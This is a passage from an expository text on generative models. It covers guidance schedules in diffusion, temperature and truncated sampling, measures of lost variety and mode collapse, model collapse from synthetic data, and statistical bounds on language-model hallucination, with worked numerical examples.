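| Repeated noising and guided denoising | 1.48 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The new sampler clearly scores better than constant guidance, but switching guidance off at high and low noise works about as well. These metrics compare the samples with real images, not with the tilted density, so they can't show whether the sampler samples from that density. Exact samples from the tilted density might even score worse, because the density differs from the data distribution whenever γ has an effect.

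*Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (Chen, Xu and Bu, 2026) learns a separate guidance strength for each noise level. The method chooses the strengths to reduce KL(q‖tilted density), where q is the distribution the guided sampler produces. This divergence splits into a reward for matching the condition and a penalty for moving away from the data as a whole, and both can be estimated from the network's scores along the sampling path. The learned guidance is weak at high noise and strongest at some of the middle levels. On ImageNet it achieved a Fréchet distance of 1.45, compared with 1.83 for the best constant strength and 1.40 for guidance over a hand-chosen range of noise levels.

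They also tested Stable Diffusion XL on captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. They measured agreement with the caption using the CLIP score, which comes from a model trained to match images with text. Raising the constant guidance strength from 5 to 9 increased this score from 0.357 to 0.362 but worsened the Fréchet distance from 24.0 to 26.1. The learned schedule whose average strength was close to 9 also had a CLIP score of 0.362, with a distance of 25.4.

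A third metric, the perceptual difference between images made from the same prompt, rose slightly with stronger constant guidance, from 0.596 to 0.605. The images may not have become more varied in content, since exaggerated colours and contrast could also increase the difference.

Strong guidance can make an image disagree with its prompt. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the prompt "a photo of four cups" produced five cups at a constant guidance strength of 9. Early in sampling, guidance turned a vague dark patch into an extra cup, and the later steps refined the cup instead of removing it. Their learned guidance schedule left the patch vague for longer and produced four cups. This single example fits their finding that guidance affects the layout most at high noise.

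### Temperature in language models

Language models have a similar control, called temperature. Sampling at temperature T raises the next-token probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 1. T = 1 changes nothing, and lower temperatures favour the likelier tokens. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy choice, which always takes the most likely token.

Temperature has the same flaw as guidance, because sharpening each step separately differs from sharpening the distribution of whole outputs. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. A has ten equally likely continuations, so each sequence starting with A has probability 0.06. B has only one continuation, so its sequence has probability 0.4. Greedy choice picks A first and produces a sequence with probability 0.06, although the sequence starting with B is almost seven times as likely.

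The table gives the probability that the output starts with A.

| Temperature | Sharpening each token | Sharpening whole sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 18% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 0.5% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0% |

At T = 0.5, sharpening whole sequences squares their probabilities. The ten sequences that start with A get a total weight of 10 · 0.06² = 0.036, and the one that starts with B gets 0.4² = 0.16, so B is more likely. Squaring only the first token's probabilities gives A a weight of 0.6² = 0.36 and B a weight of 0.16, so A is more likely. This leaves out a factor, the sum of the continuations' squared probabilities, which is 0.1 for A and 1 for B. The logarithm of this factor plays the same role as the missing Rényi term in guidance, and both depend on how spread out the possible final outputs still are.

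The most probable sequence isn't always the best answer. If the ten continuations of A are different wordings of the same answer, the model gives that answer a total probability of 60%, and greedy choice finds it. If they are ten conflicting answers, each has a probability of only 6%, and the answer that starts with B is a better choice.

Truncated sampling removes unlikely tokens altogether. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens at each step, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold. The sampler then rescales the remaining probabilities and draws from them. Truncation prevents the risk of rare mistakes from adding up over many tokens. If each token has a 1% chance of ruining the text, a 200-token text has an 87% chance of being ruined.

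The drawback is that some outputs become impossible. In the example, nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.5 keeps only A as the first token, so it can never generate the most probable sequence. KL(p‖q) is then infinite, even if the model's probabilities match the data perfectly. The user can restore this variety by removing the threshold, unlike variety lost in training.

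## Variety that goes missing

A model that never generates a swimming bird can still produce thousands of flawless pictures of birds. People can detect the omission only by comparing the whole set of pictures with the data.

### Precision and recall

*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) proposed measuring realism and variety separately. In the simplest version, precision is the probability that a generated output lies in the support of the data, and recall is the probability that a real output lies in the support of the model.

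Suppose the data have ten equally likely modes and the model produces only seven of them, with equal frequency. Every generated output is realistic, so precision is 1. Only 70% of real examples come from those seven modes, so recall is 0.7. A model that covers all ten modes evenly but produces nonsense 30% of the time has a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1. In both cases, the total variation distance between the model's distribution and the data's is 0.3.

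These definitions ignore proportions. If the data has ten equally common modes, a model that produces one of them 91% of the time and the other nine 1% of the time each has perfect precision and recall, but its total variation distance from the data is 0.81. Sajjadi and colleagues therefore used a curve instead of two numbers. Practitioners have preferred the two numbers, according to *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025).

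The usual way to estimate precision and recall is to convert each image into a list of features and draw a ball around each real image that just reaches its k-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one ball. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside balls drawn the same way around the generated images. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) showed that these estimates can fail to detect that two distributions are identical. Outliers also distort them, because a real photograph far from all others gets a huge ball, and any bad image inside it counts as realistic. *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity* (Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed, 2023) found that with many features, two models equally far from the real data can get very different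 scores. A recall of 0.68, like that of the diffusion models in the guidance experiments, therefore doesn't mean that the model can't generate images like the remaining 32% of real ones.

### What the Fréchet distance can hide

If the image-recognition features of the real and generated images have means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, the Fréchet inception distance is

|μ₁ − μ₂|² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2))

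where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a single feature with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, this is (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)².

The Fréchet distance is zero whenever the means and covariances agree, even if the distributions have different shapes. Suppose a feature takes the ten values ±1, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±5 equally often, so its mean is 0 and its variance is 11. A model that produces −5 and 5 with probability 5/24 each, and −1 and 1 with probability 7/24 each, has the same mean and variance. Its Fréchet distance is therefore 0, but its recall is only 0.4 because it produces only four of the ten values.

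Real models rarely drop modes so neatly, and Sajjadi and colleagues describe the distance as sensitive to missing modes. They object that one can't tell from a single number whether a model is missing modes or producing bad images.

### Adversarial networks and the classifier test

Mode collapse first became well known as a problem in adversarial networks. The discriminator scores one output at a time, so against a fixed discriminator, the generator minimizes its loss by producing the highest-scoring output every time. Updating the discriminator counteracts this. The ideal discriminator returns p/(p + q), so the score of perched birds falls once the generator produces too many. But the generator may then switch from perched birds to flying ones, and training can cycle between the two. In the ten-mode example, the ideal discriminator would give the three missing modes a score of 1, but the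 generator produces nothing there, so these scores don't affect its updates.

Even with an ideal discriminator, the original training objective penalises a missing mode only slightly. Training then minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the data distribution p and the model distribution q, which is the average of KL(p‖m) and KL(q‖m), where m = (p + q)/2. This divergence can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69. For the model with seven of ten modes it is 0.12, whereas KL(p‖q), which maximum likelihood minimises, is infinite.

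Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, tested how much variety was missing. They replaced every ImageNet training photograph with a generated image of the same class, trained a classifier on these images and tested it on real photographs. Their generative models included BigGAN-deep, a leading adversarial network, and VQ-VAE-2, which compresses images into tokens and generates the tokens autoregressively. The table gives results for 256 × 256 pixel images.

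| Training images | Accuracy on real photographs | Fréchet distance | Inception score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.1% | 2.5 | 332 |
| BigGAN-deep | 42.7% | 11.8 | 109 |
| BigGAN-deep, narrow noise range | 5.1% | 20.8 | 339 |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 54.8% | 38.1 | 43 |
| Real photographs compressed and rebuilt by VQ-VAE-2 | 69.9% | 8.7 | 204 |

Restricting BigGAN-deep's noise to a narrow range gave its images a higher Inception score than real photographs, but a classifier trained on these images recognised only one real photograph in twenty. VQ-VAE-2's images were more useful for training a classifier than BigGAN-deep's, although their Fréchet distance (lower is better) was over three times as large. At one intermediate noise range, BigGAN-deep's images had a better Fréchet distance (7.4) than reconstructed photographs that look nearly identical to the originals.

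The test also shows which classes a model has failed to learn. The classifier trained on BigGAN-deep images misclassified every real test photograph of balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners and spatulas. For six classes, including red foxes and strawberries, it did slightly better than a classifier trained on real photographs. When the classifier was trained on VQ-VAE-2 images, no class had zero accuracy, and accuracy was higher than with BigGAN-deep for 87.6% of classes.

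A high score doesn't prove that the distributions match, because a generator that copied its training set would also get one. A low score is stronger evidence of a problem, though either missing variety or distorted images can cause it. These numbers are for models from 2019 and don't apply to today's generators.

### Why preference training narrows a language model

A language model first learns to predict text, which penalises it heavily for ruling out anything people write. Developers then usually fine-tune it on example answers and train it further on preferences, which reward the kinds of answer that human raters favour. A common objective for preference training is to maximise

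E[r(x, c)] − β · KL(q‖q₀)

where r is the reward for answer x to prompt c, q₀ is the model before this stage, q is the model after it, and β sets the penalty for moving away from q₀. The solution is proportional to q₀(x|c) · exp(r(x, c)/β). If β is 0.1, an answer with a reward only 0.3 higher than another's becomes e³, or about 20, times as likely relative to it.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, point to a further cause, a preference among raters for familiar text. They write the reward as u + α · log q₀(x|c), where u is the answer's real usefulness and α measures this bias. The solution then becomes

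q(x|c) ∝ q₀(x|c)^γ · exp(u/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally useful answers, training raises the old probabilities to the power γ, much as sampling whole sequences at temperature 1/γ would. At γ = 5, two equally useful answers that start at 60% and 40% end up at 88% and 12%.

Zhang and colleagues looked for this bias in 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to rate an answer as more helpful if it was more probable under a base model, and the estimated α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. These estimates use the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so they support a positive α but don't give a value for γ.

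Preference training is only one cause of the lost variety. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026), Fortier, Chen and West compared successive training stages of two families of open models. Answers to the same prompt were already very similar after fine-tuning on example answers, and the later stages made them only slightly more so. A study by Liu, summarised in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), found instead that fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training reduced it. The studies measure variety in different ways, so their results don't settle how much each stage contributes.

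Fine-tuning can introduce a new favourite with enough repetition, although Fortier and colleagues argue that it can only amplify favourites from the original training. When they added one example comparing time to a sandwich, the model kept comparing time to a river, but it learned a similarly implausible metaphor after five to seven copies. Fine-tuning doesn't always reduce variety, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are too varied, and that fine-tuning on suitable data can correct either too little or too much variety.

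### The same answer from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 language models 100 open-ended prompts and drew 50 answers to each. They converted the answers into vectors that represent their meaning and measured the cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a prompt exceeded 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of the Qwen model wrote the same motto for a social media page about success.

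For comparison, randomly paired answers from the whole collection had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison is far too easy, because any two sensible answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format. They found that pairs of answers expressing different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief", had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of all same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampler meant to increase variety. The convergence is therefore real but smaller than it first appeared. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the random pairs only as a reference for scale.

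Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of them compared time to a river. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so without human answers to the same prompt, we can't tell whether the models have collapsed or are matching what people write.

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, compares models' answers with people's on simpler prompts. He asked 105 models, including several released this autumn, to name one member of each of 95 categories, and usually repeated each prompt eight times. *Oak* made up 95% of the answers for trees, and *hammer* 95% of those for tools. When asked just to pick a word, the models answered *serendipity* 46% of the time. In 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's.

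One-word answers avoid the dispute about similarity scores, since two answers either match or don't. Word frequency can't explain why the models' answers are so concentrated. If the models had picked from the same answers in proportion to how common each word is, the most popular answer would have made up 12% of the total on average, but it made up 63%.

### Flipping a coin

A request for a coin flip specifies the correct distribution, so anyone can check the results without human data. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, sent each such request to GPT-4o, a 2024 model, 200 times. The model answered heads in 85% of calls. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls.

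They then asked the model to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It answered A all 200 times, but gave the correct probabilities when asked to describe the distribution. Across five such tasks, the average total variation error was 0.52 for sampling and 0.03 for describing. In the three open model families they tested, the average errors of the versions tuned to follow instructions were 0.15 to 0.34 larger than those of their base models. In another family, OLMo 2, the error grew from 0.24 to 0.44 over three stages of tuning.

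The error is in the next-token probabilities, which the sampler draws from correctly. On some tasks, the log-probabilities of the top two answers differed by over 14. Getting a 70:30 split between those answers would take a temperature of about 17, and the service allows at most 2.

Newer models have similar biases. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports them in Gemini 3.0 Pro and finds that reordering the options can change which one the model favours. The bias can also depend on the language of the prompt. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), several models gave nearly even coin flips when prompted in one language but heavily favoured one side in another.

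### Getting variety back

Models describe distributions better than they sample from them, so one remedy is to ask the model to describe the distribution of answers. In verbalized sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, the user asks for several answers at once, with a probability for each. In creative writing, the method increased their measure of variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety.

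Rewording the prompt also helps, but less than some measures suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors in the voice of a poet who avoids clichés. The answers' vectors spread over about three times as many dimensions, but the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance.

Some methods have the model produce its own randomness. In *String Seed of Thought* (2025), the model writes a random string and applies a fixed rule to turn it into a choice. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares two strings and returns 1 if the first has the higher character at a given position. If the strings are independent and follow the same distribution, each is equally likely to have the higher character, even if the model strongly favours some characters. The probability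 of a 1 is therefore (1 − m)/2, where m is the chance that the two characters match. With 95 equally likely characters this is 49.5%, but a model that always writes the same string would never return a 1. When the distribution is known, it's simpler to let an ordinary program draw the random number.

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, change the model's probabilities by further training. Their method draws a group of answers to the same prompt and rewards each answer x with

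2 · (target probability of x − share of the other answers equal to x)

If a model simulating a fair coin produces 54 heads in 64 flips, each head scores 2 · (0.5 − 53/63) = −0.68 and each tail scores 2 · (0.5 − 9/63) = 0.71, so training makes tails more likely. In a test with a small Qwen model and a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, the model gave heads a probability of 67.8% before training and 4.1% afterwards, which is still about eight times the target. On types of distribution absent from the training, the trained model's median total variation error was 0.38 above that of a perfect sampler.

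### Training on generated data

The loss of variety can get worse when a model's outputs become training data for the next model. Rare kinds of output disappear first. One that makes up 0.1% of the outputs has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000, compared with 0.004% for one that makes up 1%. If the next model learns only the frequencies in its sample, it gives an absent kind zero probability and can't generate it for later models to learn from.

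Frequencies also drift. Suppose one kind of example makes up 10% of the real data. The first model learns that frequency from 1,000 real examples, and each later round draws 1,000 examples from the latest model. The new examples can replace the old ones or be added to them. The table shows the typical error in the learned frequency (one standard deviation, in percentage points).

| Rounds | Replacing old data | Keeping all data |
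|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 1.2 |

If each round's generated data replace the previous data, each round adds new sampling error to the error from earlier rounds, and eventually only one kind of item is left. If all data stay in the pool, the batch from round k makes up 1/k of it and adds 1/k² as much variance as the first batch. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the error levels off. The original real sample also stays in the pool, so the kinds it contains never disappear.

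This toy example reproduces the main dispute about model collapse. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported that repeated training on generated data destroys the rare parts of the distribution. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that year that the outcome is very different when generated data accumulate alongside real data. Later work largely supports both findings. According to *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), theorists have proved that variance collapses when generated data replace real data, regardless of model size, and that accumulation can be stable in the long run. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) adds that even accumulation prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions, and that the outcome also depends on the quality of the first model and the share of real data.

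A high share of fresh data helps diffusion models too. In experiments reported in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), the distribution stayed stable when 90% of each round's training data was real and new.

Part of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its error is significantly larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data. In the toy example, the pool holds a million examples after 1,000 rounds. A million real examples would give an error of 0.03 points, 40 times smaller than 1.2. By this definition the model has collapsed, even though its error is bounded.

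The toy example also assumes that every output is equally likely to enter the pool. In practice, people and filters choose which outputs to publish or keep. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* identifies biased selection as a trigger of collapse. It also cites an argument that collapse may harm small languages and marginalised communities earlier, because they are already rare in the data.

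### When the loss matters

Lost variety does the most harm when the distribution itself is the result. Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents, giving each call a different persona. Jang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o on 100 questions from real American surveys, and the total variation distance from the real answers was 0.46. For 57% of the combinations of persona and question, the model gave the same answer in all 50 repeated calls. Asking the model once for the whole population's distribution reduced the distance to 0.22, still a large error for a survey. Randomising the wording and the order of the options, while keeping the personas, reduced the distance by 21%.

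Missing variety especially distorts risk estimates, because they depend on rare cases. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), models generated heights that should have had a standard deviation of 10 cm, but the actual standard deviations were between about 1 and 6 cm. If heights are normally distributed, 2.3% of people should be more than 20 cm above the average. With a standard deviation of 6 cm, only 0.04% are, so an estimate of how many people won't fit through a low doorway could be fifty times too small.

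How much missing variety matters in training data depends on whether the generated examples replace real ones. Ravuri and Vinyals found that BigGAN-deep images from a narrow noise range were nearly useless as a replacement for real photographs, but adding some of them to the real photographs raised the classifier's accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points on a more lenient measure.

When a question has one correct answer, narrowing can help. If the correct answer has a probability of 60% and a single wrong one has 40%, sharpening at γ = 5 makes the model right 88% of the time. If the probabilities are reversed, it is right only 12% of the time. Variety becomes valuable again if a program can check the answers, as with a mathematical proof in a formal language. A model that finds a valid proof in 5% of independent attempts has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one in 100 attempts, but a model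 that keeps repeating the same wrong proof will never find one.

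## Why language models produce false statements

A language model that only copied sentences from its training data would never add a mistake to them, but it couldn't write anything new. Once a model writes new statements, some may be false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Plausible false statements like these are called hallucinations.

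Language models copy some falsehoods from their training data, but they would produce others even if all the data were true. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove that a model must make false statements about certain kinds of fact if it fits such data well. The rate depends on a quantity that can be estimated from the data.

### A world of arbitrary facts

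The proof concerns a simplified world without prompts, where a model just generates statements:

- There is a large, finite set of plausible statements, for example that a certain person ate a tuna sandwich at a certain café last Tuesday.
- Each statement is true or false, and the false ones far outnumber the true ones. For every lunch that someone ate, there are thousands that they didn't.
- A distribution p describes how often people write down each true statement. False statements have probability zero.
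- The training data are n independent documents from p, with at most one statement in each.
- The training data give no way to tell unseen statements apart. Each is equally likely to be true, and each has the same expected probability under p.

Training produces a distribution q over the same statements. The false-statement rate is the total probability that q gives to false statements.

If q equaled p, this rate would be zero. But the training data contain only some of the true statements, and the last assumption means no training method can pick out the others.

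### What calibration means here

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala's definition is about how often a model generates a statement, which is different from how likely the statement is to be true. Group together all the statements that the model generates with the same probability z. The model is calibrated if, in every group,

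average of p(x) over the group = z

Suppose the model generates each of three statements with probability 0.1, and their probabilities under p are 0.3, 0 and 0. The average under p is also 0.1, so the model is calibrated on this group even though two of the three statements are false. A perfect copy of p and a model that generates every plausible statement equally often are both calibrated, but nearly all of the second model's output would be false.

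Miscalibration is the total variation distance between q and a version of p in which each statement's probability is replaced with the average for its group. Few statements share exactly the same probability in practice, so the full definition groups statements with similar probabilities.

### Estimating what the training data missed

The missing mass is the total probability, under p, of the true statements missing from the training data. Nobody can calculate it directly, but dividing the number of statements that appear exactly once by the number of documents gives an estimate. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and Good published it in 1953.

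Suppose the training data consist of 1,000 documents with one statement each, and 200 of those statements are singletons, meaning they appear only once. If one document is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that its statement is missing from the other 999. The removed document is much like the next document from the same source, so about 20% of new documents should contain a statement that the training data lack.

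The formulas show how close the two quantities are. A statement with probability p(x) appears exactly once in n documents with probability n · p(x) · (1 − p(x))^(n−1). Summing over statements and dividing by n gives the expected singleton share, and the expected missing mass differs from it only in the exponent:

expected singleton share = Σ p(x) · (1 − p(x))^(n−1)

expected missing mass = Σ p(x) · (1 − p(x))^n

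The estimate is the number of statements that appear only once divided by the number of documents. If 1,000 documents contain 400 different statements and 200 of them appear only once, the estimate is 20%, even though those 200 are half of the different statements.

### The lower bound on false statements

A calibrated model has to give the unseen statements, in total, at least about as much probability as they have under p, which is the missing mass. It can't tell which of them are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of this probability goes to false statements. Kalai and Vempala prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

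false-statement rate ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 3R/δ − √(6 · ln(6/δ) / n)

where R is an upper limit on the ratio of true to false statements.

Suppose the estimated missing mass is 0.20 and the miscalibration is 0.05. The bound is then 0.15 minus the last two terms. With a million documents, ten million false statements for each true one, and δ = 0.01, these terms are 0.00003 and 0.006. At least 14% of the model's statements are therefore false.

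If the miscalibration were 0.20 or more, the bound would allow a rate of zero. A model that only repeats statements from its training data has a rate of zero, so its miscalibration must be at least about 0.20. The bound can't be raised much, because Kalai and Vempala show that one can't guarantee a rate above the singleton share for nearly calibrated models.

### Facts that follow from rules

The theorem applies only to arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from the rest of the data. Other facts follow from a rule. For example, a model that has learned the rule for comparing numbers can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that comparison. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for errors on facts that follow from a rule.

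The bound also doesn't apply to repeated facts. Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, and lawyers who relied on invented legal cases were fined $5,000. A published article usually appears in several places, such as its author's CV and various indexes, so few articles should be singletons. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why models invent references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be one cause, since a network has to store much besides titles.

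If half of the facts in posts about people's lunches were singletons, meaning that they appeared exactly once in the training data, the false-statement rate for those facts would be about one half. Each type of fact has its own bound on this rate, which depends on the singleton share and miscalibration for that type. More data may not lower the singleton share, because in many natural collections a constant fraction of the items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows.

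### Testing the premises

Several of the simplifications probably make the problem look smaller than it is. Real training data contain errors, the world changes after training, and some prompts have no true answer. The assumption that unseen statements are indistinguishable makes the problem look larger. For example, if Alexa had tuna for lunch on Tuesday, she probably didn't also have soup across town, and if she eats at the same café every day, a model can learn her habits.

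Kalai and Vempala allow for some structure of this kind through a number r, which limits how much more likely the most likely unseen statement can be than the average one. They then multiply the term 3R/δ by r. If many eaters are predictable, r becomes so large that the bound is useless, and a model that learns their habits may make fewer errors.

This theory also defines "true" narrowly. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that under it a fact is any statement that the source of the training data can produce. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a correct statement that Wikipedia lacks would count as a hallucination.

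In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) note that the premise allows almost no discoveries, since a discovery is a true statement absent from the training data. They add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the data make plausible, each true with a probability between α and β. The expected number of discoveries per false statement on the frontier then lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If half of the frontier statements are true, the model makes one discovery for each false statement. In the worked example, if the 15% consisted entirely of such statements, only about 7.5% of the model's output would be false.

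Researchers tested the link between singletons and discoveries by training models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and DNA changes with given effects. The correct answers came from data published after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Training sets with more singletons led to more discoveries in both model families tested, so a high singleton share isn't simply a defect in the data. The link weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated.

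### New statements without calibration

Calibration may force a model to produce false statements, but Das and Srivastava show that being uncalibrated isn't enough to avoid them. They define a model as innovating if it gives nonzero probability to statements outside its training data. The training data are all true, so a model that produces false statements must innovate. Conversely, if there are at most K true statements and U unseen ones, a model that innovates has a false-statement rate above zero with probability at least 1 − K/U, which is close to 1 when K is much smaller than U.

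The proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. On average, no more than K of them are true, so each is true with probability at most K/U. Any unseen statement that the model might generate is therefore false with probability at least 1 − K/U. The proof doesn't use calibration.

They also bound the rate. With probability at least 1 − δ,

false-statement rate ≥ (probability of unseen statements under q) · (1 − K/(δU))

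Suppose there are a million true statements and a trillion unseen ones, and δ is 0.01. Then at least 99.99% of the model's unseen output is false. If 10% of its total output is unseen, at least 9.999% of the total is false.

The number of training documents doesn't appear in this bound. Kalai and Vempala also prove a version of their theorem that doesn't assume equal expected probabilities, but its error term grows with the number of documents. With the numbers above, that version becomes useless at about 10,000 documents. Das and Srivastava show that no amount of data removes the problem as long as the model keeps innovating. More data can still help indirectly, because a smaller missing mass lets a calibrated model innovate less.

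The bound is much weaker in terms of the missing mass, which has to be divided by K + 1. In the example, a missing mass of 0.20 gives a lower bound of only 0.0000002 on the false-statement rate, before subtracting any miscalibration.

Das and Srivastava tried the idea on simple models that predict each word from the one to six words before it, trained on 2,350 short customer reviews. The researchers and four language models judged whether each output could be a review. The share of outputs that failed this test closely followed the share that was new. But the judges checked only whether a text made sense as a review, so a fluent review of a meal that nobody ate would pass. The researchers say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

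### From generating answers to checking them

Kalai and colleagues reach a similar bound by a different route, which also covers prompts and answers such as "I don't know". They turn a language model into a classifier that decides whether a response is valid. Half of the test cases are valid responses drawn from p, and half are errors chosen uniformly at random. The classifier accepts a response if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. If the classifier gets a share m of the cases wrong, then

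error rate of the model ≥ 2m − V/E − d

Here V is the number of valid responses, and d is the difference between the total probability of the accepted responses under p and under q. It is a much simpler measure of miscalibration than the earlier one.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing each kind of mistake with its weight in the test:

- If the classifier accepts an error, the model generates that error with a probability above 1/E. The error's weight in the test is only half of 1/E.
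- If the classifier rejects valid responses with total probability r under p, they make up r/2 of the test. The model must then give at least r − d to rejected responses of all kinds. The valid ones among them account for at most V/E, since none has a probability above 1/E, so the remainder goes to errors.

When the model responds to prompts, V is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt, and E is the smallest number of incorrect responses to any prompt. A question about a birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 incorrect ones. If the classifier is wrong in 10% of cases and d is 0.02, the model's error rate is at least 2 × 0.10 − 2/364 − 0.02, or about 17%.

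No classifier can do well on birthdays that are absent from the training data, so the singleton share appears again. Here a singleton is a prompt that the training data answer exactly once, not counting "I don't know". For N training examples, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton share − 2/E − (35 + 6 · ln N)/√N − d

With 100 million examples about birthdays, a singleton share of 0.20 and d = 0, the error rate is at least 18%. An efficient calibrated method has an error rate of at most about 20%, so this lower bound can't be raised much. The 2023 bound is useless for birthdays at the same level of confidence, because its term 3R/δ is 300/364, or 0.82.

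Training that reaches a minimum of the training loss leaves d near zero, provided the network is flexible enough to multiply the probabilities of all accepted responses by a common factor and rescale all probabilities to sum to 1. When the factor is 1, the slope of the loss with respect to it has size d. If d isn't zero, a small change in the factor therefore lowers the loss.

The reduction also covers errors on facts that follow from rules, since a poor model is a poor classifier. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The related DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. A better model can avoid such errors, but it can't supply a birthday that is missing from the data.

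### Why errors are inevitable only for base models

Kalai and colleagues hold that errors are inevitable only for base models, which haven't yet had further training on how to answer. They argue that a system that never errs would be easy to build from a database of answers and a calculator, if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system isn't calibrated, because it says "I don't know" far more often than that reply appears in the training data.

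This is compatible with Das and Srivastava's result. The database system avoids errors because it never produces an arbitrary fact it hasn't stored. A model that has lost its calibration but still guesses birthdays will get nearly all the unseen ones wrong.

Further training tends to reduce calibration. The probabilities GPT-4 assigned to its answers on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. Whether further training also reduces false statements depends on what it rewards.

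### How grading rewards guesses

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is always better for the expected score.

Two hypothetical models can correctly answer the same 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, one abstains and the other guesses, with a 25% chance of being right on each.

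| | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 70 |
| Wrong | 0 | 30 |
| "I don't know" | 40 | 0 |
| Score if errors cost nothing | 60 | 70 |
| Score if each error costs 1 point | 60 | 40 |

The usual score puts the guessing model first, although 30 of its answers are false. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its scoring guide might rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. They conclude that adding a few special tests for hallucination won't help much while the main tests reward guessing.

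Their proposal is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions to each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability a of being right then has the expected score

a − (1 − a) · t/(1 − t)

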